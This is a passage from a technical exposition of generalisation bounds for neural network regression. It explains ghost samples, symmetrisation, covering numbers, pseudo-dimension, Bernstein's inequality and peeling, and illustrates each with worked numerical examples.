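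Once the real sample is given, $\hat f$ is a fixed function, so each $h_{\hat f}(X_i')$ has expectation $R(\hat f)$. Averaging over both samples gives

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f) - R_n(\hat f)\big] = \mathbb E\Big[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n g_{\hat f}(X_i, X_i')\Big], \qquad g_f(x, x') = h_f(x') - h_f(x).$$

### Which terms are independent

Suppose first that $f$ is fixed in advance. Swapping $X_i$ and $X_i'$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged but changes the sign of $g_f$. So the distribution of $g_f(X_i, X_i')$ is symmetric around zero and has mean zero.

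The fitted function tends to make more mistakes on the ghost sample than on the original sample. The best of the 1,000 coin predictors made about 34 mistakes on the sample of 100 flips, and it would make about 50 on 100 ghost flips. The difference, ghost mistakes minus sample mistakes, averages about $+16$ for this predictor, whereas a predictor picked in advance is exactly as likely to have a difference of $+16$ as $-16$.

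The dependence comes only from the real half of each term. In $h_{\hat f}(X_i)$, the input $X_i$ is both the point where the function is evaluated and part of the data from which the algorithm computed $\hat f$, so these $n$ terms are not independent and their mean is not $R(\hat f)$. Given the real sample, the ghost terms $h_{\hat f}(X_i')$ are independent with mean $R(\hat f)$. A concentration inequality, which requires independent terms, therefore applies to the ghost half but not to the whole sum.

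The cover repairs this. Let $f_1, \dots, f_N$ be the centres of a sup-norm $\delta$-cover, with values in $[0, F]$, chosen before any data arrive. Some centre $f_{j^*}$ lies within $\delta$ of $\hat f$ at every input. The index $j^*$ is random, but the list is not. Since

$$|h_{\hat f}(x) - h_{f_{j^*}}(x)| = |\hat f(x) - f_{j^*}(x)|\,|\hat f(x) + f_{j^*}(x) - 2 f_0(x)| \le 2F\delta,$$

replacing $\hat f$ by its centre changes each difference by at most $4F\delta$. (Schmidt-Hieber has $9F\delta$, because that proof allows values between $-F$ and $F$ and rounds up.) Writing $g_j$ for $g_{f_j}$, we get

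$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f) - R_n(\hat f)\big]\Big| \le \mathbb E \max_{j \le N} \Big|\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n g_j(X_i, X_i')\Big| + 4F\delta .$$

Each of the $N$ sums on the right has independent terms with mean zero, so a tail bound applies to each. The probability that at least one of them is large is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities.

### Random signs

The swapping argument works for a whole class at once, without a cover. Let $\mathcal H$ be any class of functions, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ independent observations with a common distribution, and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2. The symmetrisation inequality is

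$$\mathbb E \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \Big|\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(h(Z_i) - \mathbb E\,h(Z)\big)\Big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb E \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \Big|\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(Z_i)\Big| .$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Write $\mathbb E\,h(Z)$ as the expected average of $h$ over a ghost sample $Z_1', \dots, Z_n'$. By Jensen's inequality, the supremum of an expected value is at most the expected value of the supremum. So the left side is at most $\mathbb E \sup_h |\frac1n \sum_i (h(Z_i') - h(Z_i))|$.
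2. Swap $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ for any chosen set of indices. The joint distribution stays the same, and so does the expectation, but the chosen differences change sign for every $h$ simultaneously. Since this holds for every pattern of signs, it also holds on average over random ones, and we may put $\sigma_i$ in front of each difference.
3. By the triangle inequality the sum splits into a real part and a ghost part. They have the same distribution, which gives the factor 2.

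The right side is, up to conventions, the *Rademacher complexity* of the class. It measures how closely some function in the class can match random signs. Given the observations, only the signs are random, so the right side depends on the class only through its functions' values at the $n$ observed points.

Symmetrisation loosens the bound. For $N$ functions with values in $[0,1]$, the usual bound on the right side is $2\sqrt{2 \log(2N)/n}$, which is 0.78 for the 1,000 coin predictors. Bounding the centred averages directly gives $\sqrt{\log(2N)/(2n)}$, or 0.19, and the true gap is about 0.16. The first bound is 4 times the second because the triangle inequality contributes a factor of 2 and leaving the losses uncentred contributes another.

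On its own, the inequality also gives the slow rate. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same steps to the squared loss, and its bound on the largest deviation falls with the sample size only as $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$. A faster rate requires a one-sided comparison, like the rearrangement in the first section.

### When the ghost sample is unnecessary

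With a sup-norm cover, the proof doesn't need a ghost sample. The centres $f_j$ are fixed, so $R(f_j)$ is a constant and $R(f_j) - R_n(f_j)$ is the average of $n$ independent, mean-zero terms $R(f_j) - h_{f_j}(X_i)$. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies directly.

The ghost sample even makes the bound worse. Because $X_i$ and $X_i'$ are independent,

$$\operatorname{Var} g_j(X_i, X_i') = \operatorname{Var} h_{f_j}(X_i') + \operatorname{Var} h_{f_j}(X_i) = 2 \operatorname{Var} h_{f_j}(X_i),$$

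which is twice the variance of the direct term. The largest possible size is the same in both cases, $F^2$ for functions with values in $[0,F]$. Where the variance dominates, a sum with twice the variance can stray about 41% further at the same probability. In the fast-rate bound the main term is proportional to the variance itself, so leaving out the ghost sample would reduce that part by up to half. Schmidt-Hieber uses both a sup-norm cover and a ghost sample. This costs only a constant factor, so the rate is unaffected.

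### Covers measured on the sample

The ghost sample is essential when no finite sup-norm cover exists. The previous section gave an example, the functions $\min(kx, 1)$ with $k = 1, 2, 4, \dots$ on $[0,1]$. This class does have a finite cover if we compare the functions only at $m$ given points. To build it, we start with $k = 1$ and increase $k$, taking a new centre whenever the value at one of the points has risen by more than $\delta$ since the last centre. The value at each point can rise by at most 1 in total, so there are at most $1 + m/\delta$ centres. For 2,000 points and $\delta = 0.1$ this is 20,001, so the metric entropy is at most 9.9, whereas in the sup norm it is infinite.

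Let $\mathcal N(\delta, m)$ be the number of centres needed to come within $\delta$ of every function at $m$ points, for the worst choice of points. This number is at most the sup-norm covering number, up to the convention on where centres may lie. Using it on the real sample alone fails because the centres then depend on the data instead of being fixed in advance, and because a centre that is close to $\hat f$ at the sample inputs may have a very different risk.

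A ghost sample replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ new points, so the comparison involves only $2n$ points. A cover built on those points does not depend on which member of each pair belongs to the real sample. We can therefore hold the points and the cover fixed and use coin flips to assign one member of each pair to the real sample and the other to the ghost sample.

*Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for functions with values in $[-1,1]$. It bounds the probability that some $f$ in the class has $R(f) > 2R_n(f) + y$, where $y > 0$.

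1. If such functions exist, pick one by looking at the real sample only. Given that sample it is fixed, so with probability at least 1/2 its average over the ghost sample is close to $R(f)$. (For very small $y$ this can fail, but the final bound then exceeds 1 and is trivially true.) The probability in question is therefore at most twice the probability that some function has a small real average and a large ghost average.
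2. Fix the $2n$ points and replace the function by its nearest centre on them.
3. Swap each pair with probability 1/2. Let $u$ and $v$ be a centre's squared distances from $f_0$ at the two inputs of a pair, both between 0 and 4. For a small $\theta$, consider $(1-\theta)v - (1+\theta)u$. The average of its exponential over the two orders, with a factor $\lambda$ in the exponent, is
$$e^{-\lambda\theta(u+v)} \cosh(\lambda(u-v)) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\lambda\theta(u+v) + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}(u-v)^2\Big).$$
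Because $(u-v)^2 \le 4(u+v)$, this is at most 1 when $\lambda = \theta/2$. Multiplying over the $n$ pairs makes the required difference exponentially unlikely for each centre, and summing over the centres gives
$$\mathbb P\big(\text{some } f \text{ has } R(f) > 2R_n(f) + y\big) \;\le\; 2\,\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{y}{38}, 2n\right) e^{-yn/45} .$$

The exponent is proportional to $y$ rather than $y^2$, which gives the fast rate. This scaling follows from the inequality $(u-v)^2 \le 4(u+v)$, which shows that swapping the squared distances $u$ and $v$ changes little when both are small.

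Newer work replaces the covering number with other measures of complexity but keeps the ghost sample. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) assigns a dimension to each setting of the weights. It computes this dimension from the layers' outputs on the real and ghost inputs together.

### From events to regression functions

The argument goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who announced their results in 1968 and published them in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They asked when the observed frequencies of all events in a class are close to their probabilities at once. An event either contains a point or does not, so a class produces only finitely many patterns on $2n$ points, and no cover is needed. If $m(2n)$ is the largest possible number of patterns, the probability that some event's observed frequency differs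 from its probability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$.

For the events "$X \le t$", one for each real number $t$, $m(2n)$ is only $2n + 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.30 at $n = 10{,}000$ and about 2 in a million at $n = 20{,}000$. The bound becomes small even with infinitely many events because the exponential factor shrinks much faster than $m(2n)$ grows.

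Pollard extended the method to real-valued functions in the 1980s, using covers instead of patterns. Haussler improved Pollard's inequality in 1992. His version applies to a class of functions with values in $[0,1]$. Write $Pf$ for the true mean of $f$ and $P_nf$ for its sample mean. The probability that some $f$ in the class has $|Pf - P_nf| > \varepsilon(Pf + P_nf + \alpha)$ is at most $4\,\mathbb E[\mathcal N_1]\,e^{-n\alpha\varepsilon^2/8}$, where $\mathcal N_1$ is the number of centres in a cover of radius $\alpha\varepsilon/8$ on the $2n$ points, measured in average absolute distance. The permitted deviation grows with the function's mean.

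Györfi, Kohler and colleagues (2002), in *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression*, give the version for least squares that papers on network regression often cite, as Theorem 11.4. Suppose that $|Y| \le B$ with $B \ge 1$, and that every $f$ in the class satisfies $|f| \le B$. Let

$$\widehat R_n(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big[(Y_i - f(X_i))^2 - (Y_i - f_0(X_i))^2\big]$$

be the excess risk measured on the sample. Then for all $\alpha, \beta > 0$ and $0 < \varepsilon \le 1/2$,

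$$\mathbb P\Big(\exists f: R(f) - \widehat R_n(f) \ge \varepsilon\big(\alpha + \beta + R(f)\big)\Big) \le 14\,\mathcal N_1\!\left(\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{20B}, n\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha n}{214(1+\varepsilon)B^4}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N_1(\cdot, n)$ is the covering number in average absolute distance at the worst $n$ points. There are $n$ points and not $2n$ because random signs let the proof treat the two samples separately. *Nearly Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep Super ReLU Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (2023) restates the theorem with the largest distance at the points instead of the average, which is weaker but sufficient for networks.

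With $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $\alpha = \beta = t/2$, the event becomes $R(f) \ge 2\widehat R_n(f) + t$, and the bound becomes $14\,\mathcal N_1(t/(80B), n)\,e^{-tn/(5136B^4)}$. *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) uses the bound in this form. For $B = 1$, the divisor 5,136 is about 114 times the 45 of Li and colleagues, but the two are not quite comparable because Theorem 11.4 also covers the noise, which Li and colleagues bound separately. The theorem also assumes bounded responses, which rules out the normal noise of our regression model. The usual remedy is to truncate the responses at a level that grows slowly with $n$, which adds logarithmic factors.

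### Pseudo-dimension

To use a cover on the sample, we have to bound the cover's size without knowing the sample points. The *pseudo-dimension* of a class is the largest $m$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and thresholds $y_1, \dots, y_m$ such that, for each of the $2^m$ subsets of $\{1, \dots, m\}$, some function $f$ in the class has $f(x_i) > y_i$ exactly when $i$ is in the subset. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, it is the VC dimension.

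The class $\min(kx,1)$ has pseudo-dimension 1. Increasing $k$ never lowers the function, so given two points with a threshold at each, the class cannot contain both a function that exceeds only the first threshold and another that exceeds only the second.

A standard theorem in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook on neural network learning converts this number into a cover. If the functions take values in $[0,F]$ and have pseudo-dimension $P$, then for $m \ge P$

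$$\log \mathcal N(\delta, m) \;\le\; P \log\!\left(\frac{e\,m\,F}{\delta P}\right).$$

The proof rounds the outputs to about $F/\delta$ levels and counts the patterns that remain. For the class $\min(kx,1)$ at 2,000 points with $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 10.9, close to the 9.9 from counting by hand.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that ReLU networks with $S$ parameters and $L$ layers, counting the output layer, have pseudo-dimension at most a constant times $SL \log S$, however large the weights are. Some networks reach a constant times $SL \log(S/L)$. The pseudo-dimension depends on which pairs $(x, y)$ satisfy $f(x) > y$, meaning that $f(x) - y$ is positive. So it is enough to bound the VC dimension of a network with $y$ as one extra input. *A general approximation lower bound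 in $L^p$ norm* (2022) uses the same reduction.

The upper bound comes from counting the on/off patterns of the ReLUs. For $m$ fixed inputs, the value arriving at the next layer is a polynomial in the parameters as long as no unit in the earlier layers switches at any of these inputs as the parameters vary. Low-degree polynomials have a limited number of sign patterns, and multiplying the counts layer by layer gives the bound. For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues store many labels in the binary digits of a single weight and use the later layers to read off the digit for a given input, which is why the VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters.

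For the running example, a network with 150 parameters, their explicit formula gives a pseudo-dimension of at most about 3,700. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 1/100{,}000$, the metric entropy on $2n$ points is then at most about 60,000. The sup-norm count gave a bound of 4,000 for weights in $[-1,1]$, so the pseudo-dimension bound is 15 times as large here. The sup-norm bound grows by about 450 times the logarithm of the weight limit, so the two bounds would be equal only if weights as large as $10^{54}$ were allowed.

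Pseudo-dimension is the better choice when the weights have no limit, or an extremely large one. Li and colleagues compare it with the parameter grid for ReLU networks of fixed depth and width $W$ with weights up to $T$. Apart from the common factor $W^2/n$, the parameter grid contributes about $\log(nWT)$ and the pseudo-dimension about $\log W \cdot \log n$, so the pseudo-dimension gives the smaller bound once $\log T$ is larger than roughly $\log W \cdot \log n$. *Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models* (2025) needs the pseudo-dimension because its network class restricts width, depth and output size but not the weights.

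A pseudo-dimension bound can also fail where a grid on the parameters works. Li and colleagues construct a bounded activation function with slope at most 1, partly a triangular wave, for which even a network with a single hidden unit has infinite pseudo-dimension. Larger weights make the wave oscillate faster, so there is no limit to the patterns the network can produce. With weights capped at $T$, a grid still gives a finite cover, so their regression bound for this activation function relies on the weight limit alone.

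## Bernstein's inequality: why small errors fluctuate less

The cover reduces the first part of the stochastic error to $N$ sums of independent terms with mean zero, one sum for each centre. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both limit how far such a sum is likely to be from zero. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms and leads to the slow rate, of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. With squared loss, the terms for a function close to $f_0$ have small variance, and this gives the fast rate, of order $\log N/n$.

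### The variance term and the range term

Let $U_1, \dots, U_n$ be independent with mean zero and $|U_i| \le M$, and let $v$ be the sum of their variances. Bernstein's inequality, which dates from the 1920s, is

$$\mathbb P\Big(\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n U_i\Big| \ge t\Big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2v + 2Mt/3}\Big).$$

The two terms in the denominator are equal at $t = 3v/M$. For smaller $t$, the variance term is larger and the exponent is at least $t^2/(4v)$, half the exponent for a normal variable with variance $v$. For larger $t$, the range term is larger and the exponent is at least $3t/(4M)$, so the bound on the probability still falls exponentially, but in $t$ instead of $t^2$.

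The range term is needed because rare, large values make the tail of a sum heavier than a normal tail. Suppose 10,000 independent events each have probability 1/10,000. The number of events that occur has mean 1 and variance almost exactly 1. A normal variable with this mean and variance would reach 10, nine standard deviations above the mean, about once in $10^{19}$ trials. The true probability of 10 or more events is about 1 in 9 million. The one-sided Bernstein inequality, which has no factor 2 in front, bounds this probability by 1 in 25,000.

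Solving for the deviation gives a form that is easier to use. Jiao and colleagues state it for independent variables with a common distribution and variance $\sigma^2$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, their average exceeds its mean by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \log(1/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{2M\log(1/\alpha)}{3n}.$$

The second term is of order $1/n$. The first is of order $1/\sqrt n$ if $\sigma$ stays fixed, so a fast rate requires $\sigma$ to shrink as $n$ grows. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) has a version with the second moment in place of the variance. This version is slightly weaker but sufficient for regression, where the variance is bounded by bounding the second moment.

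### What Hoeffding's inequality leaves out

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, concerns independent variables with values in an interval $[a, b]$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, their average exceeds its mean by at most

$$(b - a)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

The finite-class bound in the first section is this inequality applied to $N$ functions at once. McDiarmid's inequality, which *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* lists beside it, covers any quantity that changes by a limited amount when one observation changes, such as the largest deviation over a whole class. Its bound also depends only on ranges.

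A variable with values in $[a,b]$ has variance at most $(b-a)^2/4$. Substituting this maximum into the first term of Bernstein's bound gives exactly Hoeffding's bound. In effect, Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest variance that the range allows. This loosens the bound little for a fair coin, but a lot for a variable that is almost always close to zero.

### Functions close to the truth

The squared distance $h_f(x) = (f(x) - f_0(x))^2$ is such a variable when $f$ is close to $f_0$. If both functions take values in $[0,F]$, then $h_f$ lies between 0 and $F^2$, and so $h_f^2 \le F^2 h_f$. Taking expectations gives

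$$\operatorname{Var} h_f(X) \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[h_f(X)^2\big] \;\le\; F^2\, \mathbb E\big[h_f(X)\big] = F^2 R(f).$$

The variance is therefore at most $F^2$ times the mean. Jiao and colleagues get a factor of $4\mathcal B^2$ because their functions take values in $[-\mathcal B, \mathcal B]$ and can differ by $2\mathcal B$. This kind of bound, called the variance condition, holds automatically for squared loss with bounded functions, but other losses need it as an assumption.

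How much does it help? Take $n = 10{,}000$, $F = 1$ and a log term $\log(1/\alpha)$ of 10. This log term is about right for 1,000 functions at 95% confidence, since $\log(1{,}000/0.05) = 9.9$. For a function with mean squared distance 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality allows the sample average to be off by $\sqrt{10/20{,}000} \approx 0.022$, which is 22 times the quantity being estimated. Bernstein's allows

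$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 0.001 \cdot 10}{10{,}000}} + \frac{2 \cdot 10}{3 \cdot 10{,}000} \approx 0.0014 + 0.0007 \approx 0.002 .$$

| Mean squared distance $R(f)$ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Bernstein as a multiple of $R(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.0021 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.0051 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the source of the fast rate. When $R(f)$ is above about 0.0032, the possible error is smaller than $R(f)$, so we can tell from the sample that $f$ differs from $f_0$. In general this threshold is about $3.2\,F^2$ times the log term divided by $n$. Below it, we may not be able to tell $f$ from $f_0$, but the excess risk is already tiny.

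The bound on the variance is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose $f$ equals $f_0$ except on a region that contains 0.1% of the inputs, where $f$ is 1 and $f_0$ is 0. The squared distance then has mean 0.001 and variance 0.000999. A sample of 10,000 contains about 10 inputs from this region on average, but with probability $0.999^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-10}$ it contains none, and $f$ matches $f_0$ on the whole sample. An error of 0.001 can therefore occur at this level of probability, so no inequality could improve on Bernstein's 0.002 by much more than a factor of 2. If $f$ instead differs from $f_0$ by the same amount at every input, the squared distance has zero variance.

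The noise does not appear in these calculations, because $h_f$ involves only the functions and the inputs. Bernstein's inequality requires bounded terms, and the squared distances are bounded even when the noise is normally distributed.

### One bound for all centres

The fitted network's nearest centre $f_{j^*}$ depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for all $N$ centres at once. As in the previous section, we add up the $N$ separate probabilities, a step called the union bound. But the centres lie at different distances from $f_0$, and their sums fluctuate on different scales. Schmidt-Hieber puts them on a common scale by dividing each sum by

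$$r_j = \max\Big\{ \sqrt{R(f_j)},\; F\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} \Big\},$$

the larger of the centre's root-mean-square distance to $f_0$ and a fixed floor. The quantity to control is then the largest scaled sum,

$$T = \max_{j \le N} \Big| \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{g_j(X_i, X_i')}{r_j F} \Big| ,$$

where $g_j(X_i, X_i')$ is, as before, the squared distance at a ghost input minus the squared distance at a real one.

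The proof uses $|g_j| \le 4F^2$ and $\operatorname{Var} g_j \le 8F^2 r_j^2$. (For values in $[0,F]$ both could be four times smaller.) After the division, the terms have variance at most 8 whatever the centre, and size at most $4F/r_j$. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound give

$$\mathbb P(T \ge t) \;\le\; 2N \max_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{8tF/(3r_j) + 16n}\Big).$$

The original paper omitted $F$ from the floor and from the first term of this denominator, and Schmidt-Hieber and Vu added it to both. The floor has to contain $F$ because $r_j$ is a distance between functions, measured in the units of the response, while $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ has no units.

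The floor is needed because the scaled terms are large when $r_j$ is small. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\log N = 10$ and $F = 1$, the floor is 0.032 and the terms are at most 126. Without a floor, a centre at distance 0.001 would have a bound of 4,000 on a single term, and a centre equal to $f_0$ would require dividing zero by zero. The range term in Bernstein's inequality would then ruin the tail bound. With the floor, $F/r_j \le \sqrt{n/\log N}$, and for every $t \ge 6\sqrt{n \log N}$ the range term's upper bound is at least as large as the variance term, $16n$. Replacing the denominator by twice that upper bound gives

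$$\mathbb P(T \ge t) \;\le\; 2N \exp\!\Big(-\frac{3t}{16}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}\Big).$$

At the starting point $t = 6\sqrt{n\log N}$ the exponent is $\tfrac98 \log N$, just enough to cancel the factor $N$.

The expected value of a non-negative variable is the integral of its tail probability. Below the starting point we use the trivial bound of 1 on the probability, and above it the exponential. For $N \ge 3$, this gives

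$$\mathbb E[T] \le 6\sqrt{n\log N} + \frac{32}{3}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log N}}, \qquad \mathbb E[T^2] \le 36\,n\log N + 256\,n .$$

In the numerical example, these are about 2,200 for $\mathbb E[T]$ and 6.2 million for $\mathbb E[T^2]$. The leading term of $\mathbb E[T]$ is reasonable because the maximum of $N$ normal variables with variance $8n$ is about $4\sqrt{n\log N}$.

### From a square root to log N / n

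Whichever centre $j^*$ turns out to be, its sum is at most $F r_{j^*} T$ in absolute value. The centre lies within $\delta$ of $\hat f$, so $r_{j^*}$ is at most $\sqrt{R(\hat f)} + F\sqrt{\log N/n} + \delta$. Both $R(\hat f)$ and $T$ are random and depend on the same data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates them, $\mathbb E[\sqrt{R(\hat f)}\,T] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E R(\hat f)}\sqrt{\mathbb E[T^2]}$, and this is why the proof needs the second moment of $T$. Write $\bar R = \mathbb E R(\hat f)$ and $\bar R_n = \mathbb E R_n(\hat f)$. When $\log N \le n$, as the proof may assume because the final bound is trivial otherwise, the result is

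$$|\bar R - \bar R_n| \;\le\; 2c\sqrt{\bar R} + d, \qquad c^2 = F^2\,\frac{9\log N + 64}{n}, \qquad d = F^2\,\frac{6\log N + 11}{n} + 26F\delta .$$

The term $2c\sqrt{\bar R}$ still contains $\sqrt{\log N/n}$, inside $c$. If $\bar R$ were a fixed number, this would be the slow rate. But $\bar R$ is the quantity we are trying to bound, and it appears on both sides. Since $2c\sqrt{\bar R} \le \tfrac12 \bar R + 2c^2$, we can move half of $\bar R$ to the left and double everything:

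$$\bar R \;\le\; 2\bar R_n + 4c^2 + 2d \;=\; 2\bar R_n + F^2\,\frac{48\log N + 278}{n} + 52F\delta .$$

The term $c^2$ is of order $\log N/n$, without the square root. This step does not work with Hoeffding's inequality, because its error term does not contain $\bar R$.

The price is the factor 2 in front of $\bar R_n$. Schmidt-Hieber keeps it adjustable. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$\bar R \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)(\bar R_n + d) + \frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{\epsilon}\,c^2 ,$$

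and a matching inequality bounds $\bar R$ from below. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor on $\bar R_n$ falls to 1.1, while the factor on $c^2$ rises from 4 to 12.1.

The floor does not affect the rate, because it contributes only to $d$, and that contribution is of order $F^2\log N/n$, the same order as $c^2$. The floor matches the level below which the sample can barely distinguish a function from $f_0$.

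However, the constants are large. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\log N = 10$ and $F = 1$, the added term is 0.076, excluding the part that depends on $\delta$, while $\log N/n$ is 0.001.

Ma and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Learning using Sparse Deep Neural Networks in Empirical Risk Minimization*, use a different normalisation and no ghost sample. They measure excess risk from the best network in the class and divide each function's deviation by $\sqrt{\text{excess risk} + a}$, where $a > 0$ acts as the floor. An exact empirical minimiser has empirical excess risk at most zero, so if its ratio is also at most $\sqrt{a/2}$, its true excess risk is at most $a$. The probability that this fails is at most the covering number, at a radius proportional to $a$, times $e^{-na/C}$ for a constant $C$ that depends on the loss. Because the exponent is proportional to $a$, rather than to $a^2$ as with Hoeffding's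 inequality, $a$ can be of order $\log N/n$.

### A shorter route

Normalisation is not necessary for a finite list of functions. Each centre can have its own error bar, as in the table above, and the union bound makes all $N$ error bars hold simultaneously. Deng and colleagues do this for the excess loss under a variance condition by applying Bernstein's inequality to each centre, splitting the square root as above, and integrating the tail.

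The same argument works for the squared distances. For any $u > 0$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-u}$, every centre satisfies

$$R(f_j) \;\le\; R_n(f_j) + \sqrt{\frac{2F^2R(f_j)(\log N + u)}{n}} + \frac{2F^2(\log N + u)}{3n} .$$

The square root is at most $\tfrac12 R(f_j) + F^2(\log N + u)/n$, and therefore

$$R(f_j) \;\le\; 2R_n(f_j) + \frac{10}{3}\,F^2\,\frac{\log N + u}{n} .$$

Integrating over $u$ and passing from the centre to $\hat f$, which costs $6F\delta$, gives

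$$\bar R \;\le\; 2\bar R_n + \frac{10}{3}\,F^2\,\frac{\log N + 1}{n} + 6F\delta .$$

In the numerical example the added term is 0.0037, about a twentieth of the 0.076 from Schmidt-Hieber's constants. The difference comes from the ghost sample, the allowance for functions with values in $[-F,F]$, the rounding in the tail bound, and taking $T$ to be large for every centre at once.

### Peeling by risk level

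Schmidt-Hieber's normalisation and the shorter route both rely on a finite list that does not depend on the data. When the cover depends on the sample points, or the proof works with the whole infinite class, a third method, *localisation*, is more common. It treats functions with small excess risk separately, since their variance is small. *Peeling* extends this to the whole class by dividing it into shells, with the excess risk doubling from each shell to the next. If the innermost level is $r_0 = 0.01$ and no excess risk exceeds 1, seven doublings are enough.

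Jiao and colleagues use this method with Bousquet's inequality, which extends Bernstein's from one function to the largest deviation over a class. Let $S$ be the supremum of $\sum_i (g(Z_i) - \mathbb E\,g(Z))$ over a class of functions with $|g| \le M$, and let $v$ be the largest variance of any of these sums. Then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$S \;\le\; \mathbb E[S] + \sqrt{2\big(v + 4M\,\mathbb E[S]\big)\log(1/\alpha)} + \frac{2M\log(1/\alpha)}{3} .$$

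For a single function, $\mathbb E[S] = 0$ and Bousquet's inequality becomes Bernstein's. For a class, $\mathbb E[S]$ has to be bounded separately, using symmetrisation and a cover. Over a whole network class, the usual bound on $\mathbb E[S]/n$ is of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. As Jiao and colleagues point out, replacing McDiarmid's inequality with Bousquet's therefore does not give a fast rate by itself, and the class also has to be localised.

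Their proof has four steps, which we can follow for squared loss with predictions and responses in $[-\mathcal B, \mathcal B]$.

1. Take only the functions with excess risk at most $r$. The excess loss of each has second moment at most $16\mathcal B^2 r$.
2. Cover this smaller class from inside, so that the centres have excess risk at most $r$ too. Moving the centres of the full cover into the smaller class, as in the section on covering numbers, doubles the radius. Symmetrisation then bounds the expected largest deviation by a constant times $\mathcal B\sqrt{rH/n} + \mathcal B^2H/n$ plus the cover's resolution error, where $H$ is the logarithm of twice the covering number.
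3. Apply Bousquet's inequality at the levels $r_0, 2r_0, 4r_0, \dots$ For the $k$-th doubling, increase the log term by $k$, so that the failure probabilities form a convergent series. The log term grows by 1 per level while the risk doubles, so if $r_0$ is a large enough multiple of $\mathcal B^2H/n$ plus the resolution error and a term for the confidence level, the deviation is at most a quarter of the risk level everywhere.
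4. Take any function with excess risk above $r_0$ and the smallest level that contains it. This level is less than twice the function's excess risk, so its deviation is at most half of its excess risk. Its excess risk is therefore at most twice its empirical excess risk. For functions below $r_0$, the same bound holds with $r_0/2$ added.

As before, the excess risk is at most twice the empirical excess risk, plus a term of order $\mathcal B^2\log N/n$, plus the cover's resolution. Unlike Schmidt-Hieber's proof, this one does not specify its constants, and it needs bounded noise because the responses enter the excess loss. But it can use a covering number measured on the sample points, so it also applies to classes that have a pseudo-dimension bound but no finite sup-norm cover.

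Peeling can use the ordinary Bernstein inequality instead of Bousquet's if a sup-norm cover is available. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) groups the candidates by excess risk, chooses new centres so that each has a risk in roughly the same range as the functions it represents, and applies Bernstein's inequality to each centre. Union bounds over the centres and the risk ranges then give a result with explicit constants.

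*Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) instead uses the pairwise swaps of the previous section to prove a Bernstein inequality that holds for all functions in a class at once. Its leading term depends on each function's own second moment. The cover is again built on the pooled points of the two samples. The proof first bounds the deviations for one value of a tuning parameter, then chooses the best value for each function from a finite grid. The grid serves much the same purpose as the shells, since the best value depends on the function's second moment.

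None of these methods can do better than order $1/n$ in the sample size $n$. For example, if $f_0$ is constant and the noise variance is 1, the average of the $n$ responses estimates $f_0$ with an expected squared error of exactly $1/n$. Deng and colleagues prove lower bounds with and without a variance condition. In each case they construct two distributions that cannot be reliably told apart from $n$ observations, but whose best predictions are different constants in an interval $[0,s]$. The excess risk under one of the two is at least $s/(12\sqrt n)$ without the condition and at least $s^2/(128n)$ with it. Neither lower bound contains the covering number, so they confirm the powers of $n$ but not the factor $\log N$.

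## The complete bound, step by step

The full bound also requires a limit on how closely the fitted network can follow the noise, and a comparison of its empirical risk with that of the best network in the class. Schmidt-Hieber combines these with the Bernstein argument in Lemma 4 of the paper, which bounds the excess risk from above and below.

### The statement

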